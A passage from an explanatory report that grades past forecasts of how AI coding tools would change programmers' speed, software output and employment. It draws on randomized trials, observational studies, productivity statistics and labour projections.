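Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. The 44% of programmers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the rest, and the slowdown didn't shrink over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The sample is a better reason for doubt, since it had only 16 programmers, and keen AI users may have stayed away because they didn't want to give up AI on half their tasks. Becker and colleagues say that their result doesn't show that AI slows down most developers, and that it is consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

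After the trial, 69% of the participants kept using Cursor. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have been willing to work more slowly in exchange, although they estimated that AI had not slowed them down.

### The trial as a forecasting test

METR had also asked people to predict the trial's result. These forecasts date from 2025, later than the other predictions scored here. But they are numerical and have a definite outcome, which makes the trial one of the clearest tests of forecasts in this field.

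| Who | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The 16 programmers, forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| The 16 programmers, estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

All the average forecasts predicted that AI would save time, but the programmers took longer with it. If the work took 100 minutes without AI, the economists expected it to take 61 minutes with AI, and it actually took 119, nearly twice as long as they expected. METR had told the experts about the study's design, the projects and how much experience the programmers had with AI tools. It also paid them for accuracy. The experts forecast the time without AI divided by the time with it, and could earn up to $50 minus $50 times the squared error, with a minimum of zero. About a third of them could earn twice as much. A forecast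 of 39% less time is a ratio of 1.64, and the true ratio was 0.84, so that forecast would have earned about $18. Because of the minimum, the payment rule isn't quite proper in the sense that applies to the Brier score, but it is hard to see how that could have pushed nearly 90 people in the same direction.

A likelier cause of the experts' error is the published evidence. Becker and colleagues list six earlier studies, with gains of 21%, 26%, 37%, 55%, 56% and 65%. The studies used different measures, so their average of 43% is crude, but it is close to what the experts predicted. Anyone who relied on the literature would have made the same kind of error. Becker and colleagues point out that none of the six combined models at least as strong as GPT-4 with real tasks, programmers who knew the code well and a measure fixed in advance.

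The programmers' mistake is more surprising, because they had watched themselves work and still believed after the trial that AI had saved them a fifth of their time. They were too optimistic about all the tasks, but they could tell which ones suited AI, and it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. Their predicted times also correlated well with the real ones (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

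Programmers don't always overestimate how much AI helps them, so a survey can't be corrected by a fixed amount. The freelancers in the web-server experiment underestimated it. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR doubts that the effects are this large. Its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered the gap between what participants in METR's trial believed and what the trial measured.

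### Why the 2026 update gave no clear answer

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were already in everyday use. It included 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. The programmers again listed their tasks before a random draw decided, for each one, whether they could use AI.

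In February 2026 METR published the results and in the same post advised against relying on them. For the ten returning programmers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new programmers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that would have shown it were missing from the study.

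These selection effects, and the related problems with measurement, don't all push the estimate the same way.

- Some programmers refused to take part, because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. They were probably the ones who gained most, so their absence makes the speed-up look too small.
- Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. This also makes the speed-up look too small.
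- METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Money had been a reason to put up with working by hand, so the cut probably made the refusals and the withheld tasks more common.
- Some programmers didn't finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the average time without AI is too low and the speed-up again looks too small.
- Some ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy. If they counted the whole wait as time on the task, AI looks slower than it was. If they counted only the minutes when they were paying attention to it, the figure is closer to the truth but depends on their memory.
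- Some chose different kinds of task because they had agents, which can make AI look more valuable than it is. Saving ten hours on a job that nobody would have done by hand isn't worth ten hours.
- Some said the quality of the finished work differed, for instance in how many tests they wrote. The bias could go either way, depending on which version was better.

A trial can miss nearly all of the time AI saves if programmers withhold the tasks it speeds up most. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take AI two hours and him 20. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the programmer withholds the tenth task, the trial measures no saving.

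In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's data to try to estimate how much the selection mattered. TFD found a 6% speed-up overall, with 12% on tasks where the programmer had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The programmer who gained most had a speed-up of 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and programmers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the best of those in the data, which gave a speed-up of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large speed-up and didn't offer the figure as a best guess. Even this method can't reveal tasks like the one that takes 20 hours by hand, because nobody submitted them.

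METR expects the problem to get worse, because the more useful AI becomes, the harder it is to find anyone who will work without it. Microsoft ran into an early version of this in April 2023, when its control group asked for Copilot. METR's plans include shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and deciding who can use AI person by person instead of task by task. Assigning people this way would make it harder for them to avoid particular tasks, but would drive away even more of those who rely on AI.

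### Studies of agents later in 2026

The largest randomized trial so far took place in August 2026, and its results aren't in the public registry yet. Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered the design under the title *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*. They randomly assigned 6,806 employees of a large Indian IT company to work for a day with no AI, with Copilot limited to Anthropic's small Haiku model, or with Copilot and stronger Claude models as well. Each person got 14 tasks in an internal program whose code had never been online, so neither the people nor the models could have seen it before. The company removed everyone's existing AI access without notice, which should prevent the kind of refusals METR encountered.

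Bennett and colleagues removed every task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt, so the trial will probably understate how much AI helps with ordinary work. Some task descriptions are precise specifications and others are transcripts of interviews with non-technical customers. The team predicts that AI will help less with the interviews.

Other studies from 2026 either lack random assignment or have very few participants. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and a similar Copilot tool.

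The study compared engineers who had started using either tool by the second week of January 2026 with colleagues who never used them. The engineers with agents merged more pull requests per day, and the gain lasted, whereas in an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects it faded after a few months. But data from Copilot's company trials show that this kind of comparison can be far off.

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports the opposite result from a very small test. On the first of two test days, robotics developers finished 3 of 12 tasks in time with an agent and 9 of 12 without one. On one task with a 30-minute limit, both developers with the agent ran out of time, while the two without it finished in 14 and 26 minutes. A general agent may be at a disadvantage because robotics code is specialized. Two people per condition is also too few to separate the agent's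 effect from differences in skill.

Measuring speed on the first task can also miss later drawbacks. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who used coding agents solved the initial task more accurately but understood the resulting code less well, and did no better when they had to extend it. They still preferred having the agent.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) also challenges forecasts that better models would make programmers faster. From 12 June to 1 July 2026, a US export-control directive cut off all customers' access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model. The best model left to them, Opus 4.8, scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding skill. The paper uses the interruption as a natural experiment, comparing how often projects merged Fable 5 users' pull requests before, during and after it with the merge rate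 for developers who never used the model. It concludes that the higher-scoring model did not get more work done. The study compares two strong models, and a merge rate isn't a measure of speed, so it doesn't show that agents are no better than the completion tools of 2022.

### Why the trials disagree

The results of the main trials are below, on a common scale. The figure for the three companies is converted from output, assuming that people worked the same hours.

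| Trial | Tool | Work | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | One small new program | −56% |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–2023 | Normal work at three companies | About −21% |
| Paradis and colleagues | Three AI features at Google | One complex set task | About −21% |
| Becker and colleagues | Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | Own tasks in large, familiar projects | +19% |
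| METR, returning programmers | Agents, from August 2025 | Own tasks | −18%, could be zero |
| METR, new programmers | Agents, from August 2025 | Own tasks, more varied projects | −4%, could be zero |

Better tools alone can't explain the pattern, because Cursor in 2025 was far more capable than Copilot in 2022, yet the result was worse. The biggest difference between the web server experiment and METR's first trial was how well the programmers knew the code. The freelancers were writing a program from scratch, while METR's programmers were maintaining projects they had worked on for years. Within METR's trial, AI also slowed programmers down more on familiar tasks.

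*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) also found that the setting matters. It combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity from 2022 to 2025, using Hedges' g, the gap between the two groups divided by the typical spread of individual results. The overall effect was 0.33, or a third of that spread. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two could not be distinguished from zero. Studies with a lower risk of bias also showed smaller effects (0.08 against 0.50), although that difference could be chance.

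Maier and colleagues saw no increase in the effect from 2022 to 2025 and suggest that model power may not drive productivity. Their evidence is thin because each point in their series pools all the studies up to that date, so a recent improvement would barely change it. Their search also ended in 2025, before most studies of agents. METR's two trials allow a more direct comparison and suggest improvement. Programmers took 19% longer with AI in the first trial, and those who returned for the second took 18% less time with it. However, the two confidence intervals overlap slightly, and the ten who returned may not be typical of the original 16.

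Experience is the weakest of the three explanations. Peng and colleagues found larger gains for less experienced programmers, but the result just missed statistical significance. Cui and colleagues found that newer employees at Microsoft raised their output by 27–39%, depending on the measure, and longer-serving ones by 8–13%, but those differences weren't statistically significant either. Maier and colleagues couldn't confirm an effect of experience. The evidence is unclear partly because years of programming and years in one codebase are different things. A veteran who has just joined a company may gain as much from AI as a beginner because neither knows the code.

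### Grading the forecasts

| Forecast | Deadline | Reasoning | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, 2021: companies build software "orders of magnitude faster" | None | Extending a trend | Too vague to score |
| Deniz and colleagues, 2023: coding tasks up to twice as fast | None | Extending a trend, interested party | Too vague to score |
| McKinsey, 2023: under 10% of time saved on complex tasks | None | Present faults | Partly borne out |
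| McKinsey, 2023: gains worth 20–45% of software engineering spending | None | From a task to a whole job, interested party | Too vague to score |
| Cuomo, 2023: junior developers gain 14%, almost twice other roles | 2024 | Model of one project | Partly borne out |
| Economics and machine-learning experts, 2025: 38–39% less time in METR's trial | End of the trial | Probably extending earlier results | Wrong |
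| METR's programmers, 2025: 24% less time | End of the trial | Own experience | Wrong |

Forrester's forecast of a tenfold gain is the boldest, and none of the trials comes near it. The tasks that people withheld from METR may include some with a tenfold gain, such as the one that takes two hours instead of 20, but a few such tasks don't make a company ten times faster. Forrester gave no date, so its forecast can't be proven wrong.

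McKinsey estimated that AI "could" deliver a gain worth 20–45% of spending on the whole software engineering function. No trial has measured budgets, so although the 26% gain in output per Copilot user falls inside that range, it doesn't confirm the estimate. The warning about complex tasks held up better than the headline, but only partly. Gains did shrink in large and complicated projects, and in METR's first trial they became losses. However, Google's engineers saved about 21% of their time on a complex task, and by 2026 agents could do some very large jobs mostly by themselves.

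Cuomo was right that junior developers would gain more. In the Microsoft trial, junior developers' output rose 21–40% and senior developers' rose 7–16%, so his 14% was too low for the juniors. The statistical evidence for the gap is weak, and he was describing one insurance project, so "too vague to score" would also be a reasonable grade.

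## Forecasts of how much more software would be produced

A programmer who finishes coding tasks in half the time may not ship twice as much software, because someone still has to decide what to build, check the code, release it and find people who want it. Forecasting output from coding speed required assumptions about this other work, and OpenAI's Codex team in 2021 and GitHub in 2023 made very different ones.

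### "Somewhat" cheaper, or $1.5 trillion

Chen and colleagues put their economic forecast in an appendix to the Codex paper and called it "highly preliminary". They thought Codex "may somewhat reduce the overall cost of producing software", but gave no figure or date. They expected the fall to be modest because programmers also confer with colleagues, write design specifications and upgrade old systems. Even a perfectly accurate model, they argued, wouldn't bring the labour cost of writing code down to zero, since someone would still have to describe the task precisely and review the result. They also warned that if people used the tools to write more and sloppier code, the efficiency gain could be an illusion, because the time saved on writing would go into code review and testing.

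GitHub published a much more specific forecast in June 2023. *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) used a five-step calculation to estimate that AI coding tools could add as much as $1.5 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Iansiti and Richards worked at the consulting firm Keystone.AI.

1. The 934,533 Copilot users in their data accepted about 30% of its suggestions.
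2. They treated this as a 30% gain in productivity.
3. They expected the number of professional developers to grow from 27 million to 45 million by 2030. A 30% gain would then be worth 13.5 million extra developers, but they wrote 15 million.
4. The recruitment firm Korn Ferry had forecast a worldwide shortage of 85.2 million skilled workers in 2030, at a cost of $8.4 trillion, or nearly $100,000 per missing worker.
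5. Multiplying 15 million by $100,000 gives $1.5 trillion.

Without the rounding in the last three steps, the answer is $1.33 trillion. More importantly, the calculation works only if all 45 million developers get the full gain, each extra "effective developer" is worth as much as a real skilled worker, and customers want all the additional software. Dohmke and colleagues thought demand would exceed even this larger supply. They called the estimate conservative because other studies had found gains of 46% and 55%, and because it left out any new demand that cheaper software might create.

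The second step is the weakest, because an acceptance rate is not the share of code that AI writes, and neither one measures a gain in output. Dohmke and colleagues justified the step with surveys in which people who accepted more suggestions also felt more productive, but that correlation doesn't show how large the gain is. A later study suggests that the share of code and the gain in output can differ widely. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised developers' quarterly output of public code by 3.6%.

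### How much of the job is coding

The calculation that turned a 55.8% saving on coding into a 21% saving on the working day can be done for any division of time. Suppose coding takes up a share s of working time and the tool cuts coding time by a fraction r. The time needed for the whole job, compared with before, is:

1 − s × r

If coding is 30% of the job and takes 55.8% less time, as in the web-server trial, the whole job takes 1 − 0.3 × 0.558 = 0.83 of the original time, so a programmer can do about 20% more work. Even if coding took no time, the other 70% of the job would remain, and output could rise by at most 43%. This is Amdahl's law, which programmers use to work out how much faster a program gets when one part of it is sped up. To reach GitHub's 30% by speeding up coding alone, Copilot would have had to cut coding time by 77%.

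Agents change the calculation because they can do more than write code. The table below uses an invented division of 100 hours of work and shows how long that work would take with different kinds of help.

| What AI does | Coding | Testing | Review | Everything else | Total hours | Extra output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 100 | |
| Cuts coding by 55.8% | 13 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 83 | 20% |
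| Cuts coding and testing by 80% | 6 | 4 | 15 | 35 | 60 | 67% |
| The same, but review takes twice as long | 6 | 4 | 30 | 35 | 75 | 33% |
| Cuts coding, testing and review by 80% | 6 | 4 | 3 | 35 | 48 | 108% |

An agent that codes and tests very quickly loses half its benefit if its code takes twice as long to review. With this division of time, a team can double its output only if AI takes over most of the reviewing too, or people review less.

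### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

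AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed, and found a gain of 1.46 times. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, so it could have come from better models and AI review or from something unrelated. The true effect of AI is therefore probably between about 1.5 and 2.1 times. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, and most of the gain came later, among heavy users.

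The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, He and colleagues found, so developers did not hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Longer working time explained at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since the start of 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where it could have been chance. The smaller gain in older repositories fits the slowdown in METR's first trial.

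The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. Chen and colleagues correctly predicted that the pressure would move to review, but they expected people to spend more time on it, whereas this company mostly handed it to AI.

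Quality did not visibly suffer, as the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, did not rise. But programmers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and He and colleagues warn that reverts do not capture many defects, outages and long-term maintenance costs. They treat the company as close to a best case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure is roughly $19 per pull request, more than ten times as much as before, but still only about 3% of the monthly cost of Welsh's $312,000-a-year engineer.

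Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests in AI research and development projects at 224 organizations. Throughout the period studied, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. However, the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people account for it. People who run fleets of agents were already getting less review than others in early 2024, before agents, when their rate was about 50%, and it later fell below 30%.

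*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that when people worked with AI, contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Most of the pull requests closed with no explicit review.

### From lines of code to downloads

A pull request is still only an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to released software. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 too many developers who seemed not to use AI were using it privately. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The effects are cumulative from left to right, since people who use agents usually keep the older tools.

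| What they counted | Code completion | Agents working alongside the programmer | Agents working alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +66% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

Developers with all the tools changed 17 times as many lines of code but published only 30% more releases, which are packaged versions of a program that people can install. Agents that work alone had a larger effect on pull requests than on commits, probably because they open pull requests themselves.

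Demirer and colleagues didn't assign the tools at random, so the gains may partly reflect people adopting a tool just as they start a busy project. To check for this, they ran the same comparison on two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a 23% rise. This bias could therefore explain some of the 109% gain for agents, but probably not most of it. The estimate for pull requests with code completion, 11%, is lower than the 26% from the three-company trials but within those trials' wide margin of error.

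To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues modelled software production as a series of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. What matters is how well extra code can make up for limited human effort. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A value of zero means that the two are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and higher values mean that one can more easily replace the other. Their estimate was 0.25, which is low. If human effort at a stage stays the same while the supply of code becomes unlimited, output at that stage rises by at most a factor of:

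(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ is the percentage by which the stage's output initially rises for each 1% of extra code. If θ is 0.5 and σ is 0.25, the exponent is −1/3 and the limit is 1.26. Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, so unlimited code adds only another five percentage points. The model leaves out one way around the limit, which is for programmers to spend the time they save on coding at the later stages.

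Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether anyone used the new software, with data from the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading programs. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores, risen more mildly on Google Play and hardly changed on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't rise on any of the four. A growing share of the new apps found almost no audience. It isn't clear from the data whether many of these apps aren't very good or people need longer to discover them.

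This is direct evidence against GitHub's assumption that the world would absorb all the extra software, but only for software the public can download. The study doesn't cover programs that companies build for their own use or sell to other companies. A bank that automates its paperwork, for example, creates value that download counts don't measure, and Dohmke and colleagues expected much of the demand to come from industries such as finance and manufacturing.

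### What the productivity statistics show

Economy-wide statistics should capture some of this hidden software, because a company that automates its paperwork needs fewer hours of work for the same output. So far, an effect is hard to find. Furman (2026), a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, looked at the US economy in November in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. He wrote that signs of higher productivity from AI exist but are "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock-market boom. But these gains come from extra spending and would have happened even if AI had not yet made anyone more productive.

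Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That matches the average rate Furman calculated for the years since late 2019, most of which came before agents. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's effect on overall productivity appeared small and that the recent pickup mostly predated generative AI. It also noted that software prices had risen, perhaps partly because sellers had added AI features. Chen and colleagues were forecasting production costs rather than prices, but customers aren't getting cheaper software yet.

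Growth was even weaker by another measure, total factor productivity, which is the part of growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain. Adjusted for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment, it grew 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, while output per hour grew about 2.5%.

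The best evidence on the other side comes from the information sector, which includes software publishers, telecoms, broadcasting and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy. The sector's growth was about six points above its average of 7.68% a year since 2010. AI coding tools may explain some of that difference, but so may the boom in data centres, which produce a lot with few workers. The sector also employs only 1.8% of US workers, and many programmers work elsewhere.

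### Grades, and what GitHub's forecast still needs

| Forecast | Deadline | Reasoning | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2021: software costs fall "somewhat" | None | From a task to a whole job | Too vague to score |
| Chen and colleagues, 2021: work other than coding limits the gain | None | From a task to a whole job | Borne out |
| Dohmke and colleagues, 2023: as much as $1.5 trillion of extra world output | 2030 | From a task to a whole job, interested party | Not yet due |

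The Codex team's forecast about cost can't be scored, because "somewhat" could mean 5% or 40%. Their claim about the limit is testable, because it implied that the amount of finished software would increase less than the amount of code. This fits the finding that developers released 30% more software while making 179% more commits. The team also made this forecast against their employer's commercial interest.

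Both forecasts extrapolated from one task to the whole job. Chen and colleagues listed the other parts of the job and allowed for them, but Dohmke and colleagues left them out. Their 30% forecast still matches the rise in releases among developers who had adopted all the tools by 2026. The match is a coincidence, because Dohmke and colleagues based the figure on how often people accepted Copilot's suggestions in 2023, and agents produced most of the later gain.

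Reaching $1.5 trillion would take three changes. Nearly every developer would have to use the tools. If 79% of 45 million developers used them and produced 30% more, the gain would be equivalent to 10.7 million extra developers, worth only $1.1 trillion at GitHub's value per developer. AI would also have to speed up review, release and deciding what to build, since writing more code now adds little to what reaches users. And the extra software would have to be worth as much as what developers already make. New apps that nobody uses are worth almost nothing, so most of the value would have to come from software inside companies.

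AI as a whole may still produce the forecast total. In Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an interview article in the Chinese business daily Yicai, Furman estimated that AI had added about 0.5 percentage points to US growth in total since 2019, or $170 billion a year in an economy of about $34 trillion. If every other country had gained in proportion, the world total would be about $650 billion a year from all uses of AI, not just programming. But Furman also expected US productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. After four years, that extra percentage point would add about $1.4 trillion a year in the United States alone. Even then, anyone scoring the forecast in 2030 would have to work out how much of the gain came from programmers before crediting GitHub's forecast.

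## Forecasts of the total number of programming jobs

In its $1.5 trillion estimate of 2023, GitHub assumed that the number of professional developers would grow quickly until 2030. That year, the head of another AI company predicted that there would soon be no programmers. Both expected AI to let each programmer produce much more, but they disagreed about whether employers would respond by making more software or by hiring fewer people.

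### Forecasts that programmers would disappear

In his January 2023 essay, Welsh predicted that people would have at most a supervisory role, but he did not estimate how many jobs would disappear. His slides from that May showed the software team of the future as a human product manager, an AI that writes the code and a human who reviews it. He expected programming to become a technical skill needed in a few specialized occupations, like electrical engineering, while most people who build software would tell an AI what they want. His forecast therefore implies far fewer programmers and many more people who make software.

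Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, told the bank Goldman Sachs that AI would replace programmers in five years, according to *AI will replace programmers in 5 years* (Agarwal, 2023), a news summary dated 1 April. As evidence, he claimed that AI already wrote 41% of new code on GitHub. He was probably overstating AI's share, because 41% is close to GitHub's own figures for Copilot, which counted only files where Copilot was switched on.

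Fox Business' *AI will replace outsourced coders in India in 2 years* quotes a podcast version of Emad Mostaque's forecast, "no programmers in five years", and reports how he later qualified it. On a call with UBS analysts in July 2023, he said that he had meant traditional coders. He expected AI to work as a "co-pilot" and companies to need fewer people for "classical programming", but he left open whether they would need those people for something else. With this qualification, the forecast would come true if every programmer used AI in 2028, even if the profession had doubled in size.

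On the same call he made a bolder forecast with an earlier deadline. In India, he said, "outsourced coders up to level three programmers will be gone" within a year or two, whereas "in France, you'll never fire a developer". He assumed the technology would have opposite effects under different labour laws.

### Forecasts that there would be more work

In 2021, Nat Friedman wrote that "the problems we spend our days solving may change" and that there would always be problems for humans to solve. He predicted that some work would remain, but not how many people would do it.

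Some programmers quoted by Visual Studio Magazine at the time said more explicitly that they expected demand to rise. One wrote that programmers had always found new uses for extra productivity, because "there's no limit to our wants". But the commenter who compared programmers to secretaries expected one person to do the work of ten and later of a hundred, until a few very productive people were left and ordinary office staff wrote the rest of the code themselves. Welsh made a similar prediction two years later.

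Loukides (2023) replied to Welsh that July in *Fearing the Wrong Thing*, arguing that the only thing programmers should fear is failing to move to AI-assisted programming. This is advice for individual programmers, and it could be right for everyone who follows it even if the total number of jobs falls.

### How price and demand decide the number of jobs

Suppose AI lets each programmer produce g times as much software. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that programmers' pay is the only cost of software and that customers get the whole saving, so the price falls to 1/g of what it was. The number of jobs then depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε stays the same at every price, customers buy g^ε times as much. Each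 programmer makes g times as much, so the number of programmers changes by a factor of:

g^(ε − 1)

If ε is above 1, the number of jobs grows. If it is below 1, the number shrinks.

| Output per programmer | Jobs if ε = 0.5 | Jobs if ε = 1 | Jobs if ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as much | −12% | No change | +14% |
| Twice as much | −29% | No change | +41% |
| Ten times as much | −68% | No change | +216% |

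Forecasters who agreed about how good the tools would get could therefore disagree completely about jobs. The commenter who saw no limit to people's wants was assuming a high ε, while Mostaque's argument about India holds only if ε is low.

Demand can also grow for reasons other than price, such as cars and household appliances now containing software. If customers want D times as much software at any given price, the factor becomes D × g^(ε − 1). A rise in the number of jobs therefore doesn't prove that ε is above 1.

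The evidence on ε for software is thin. The Federal Reserve staff paper found that software prices had risen by 2026, so most customers have not yet had the price cut that is supposed to increase demand. Demirer and colleagues found that extra apps attracted no extra use, which suggests a low ε for software that the public downloads. But software publishers employ only about 10% of US developers. Most of the rest write programs for their own employer or a client, where the price that matters is the cost of a project. If that cost halves, an employer may approve projects it had shelved.

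### What "GPTs are GPTs" measured

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the best-known economic study of the period, measured how exposed occupations were to language models but did not try to estimate demand. It used 19,265 tasks from a US government database of 1,016 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time for each task by at least half without making the result worse. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that pass this test.

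"GPTs are GPTs" (2023) estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected by language models, and that about 19% could have at least half affected. The estimate depends heavily on the software that companies build around the model. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, but up to 49% did once the raters allowed for other tools. Jobs that rely on programming skills tended to have high exposure.

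These percentages measure exposure to the technology, not expected job losses. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that exposure does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them, and that they were not predicting when anyone would adopt the technology. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which sold the models.

Exposure alone doesn't determine whether employment will rise or fall. For example, a hypothetical job has ten tasks that each take four hours a week, and six of them are exposed, so its exposure is 60%. Halving the time for those six saves 12 hours, so the worker can do 43% more in a 40-hour week. By the formula above, employment in that occupation falls by 16% if ε is 0.5 and rises by 20% if ε is 1.5.

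In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began publishing its own AI exposure categories. TechInformed reports that the Bureau warned people not to read them as forecasts of employment, wages or worker replacement.

### The official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year projections every year for about 800 occupations. It separates software developers, who design applications and systems, from computer programmers, who mainly write, modify and test code. Copilot's work was closer to that of programmers, but theirs is a small occupation. In 2024 there were 1,693,800 developers, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, and 121,200 programmers, according to the Bureau's *Computer Programmers*.

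Two sets of Bureau of Labor Statistics employment projections date from the period of the early forecasts. *Occupational projections overview, 2021–31* (DeZarn, Ilic-Godfrey and Krutsch, 2023) shows the number of software developers growing from 1,425,900 in 2021 to 1,796,500 in 2031. *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2022–32* shows it growing from 1,594,500 in 2022 to 2,004,900 in 2032. The Bureau projected that the number of computer programmers would fall by 10% in the first set and 11% in the second, and two career guides, Truity's *Computer Programmer* and CareerFitter's *Computer Programmer*, repeat these figures. It published the first projected decline in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

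| Projection period | Software developers | Computer programmers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–31 | +26.0% | −10% |
| 2022–32 | +25.7% | −11% |
| 2023–33 | +17.9% | −9.6% |
| 2024–34 | +16% | −6% |
| 2025–35 | +10% | Decline |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected software developers to gain 410,400 jobs between 2022 and 2032. The newest edition of its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects a gain of only 174,700 between 2025 and 2035. That is 10% growth, about three times what the Bureau projects for all occupations.

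The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment by estimating how many people each of about 300 industries will employ and what share of them will work in each occupation, such as software developer or programmer. It then adds up the results for each occupation. In its 2022–32 projections, the Bureau assumed that new technology changes employment gradually. It mentioned AI mainly as a reason for more hiring, because companies that wanted automation would need people to build it.

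The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) describes its results as what one would expect if certain assumptions held, including full employment and technological progress at its historical pace, and does not call them forecasts. It warns that the method is "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than that. It also explains that if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the projections would show more output and the same number of jobs. That result follows from the assumption of full employment, so the projected growth is not evidence that AI has no effect on jobs.

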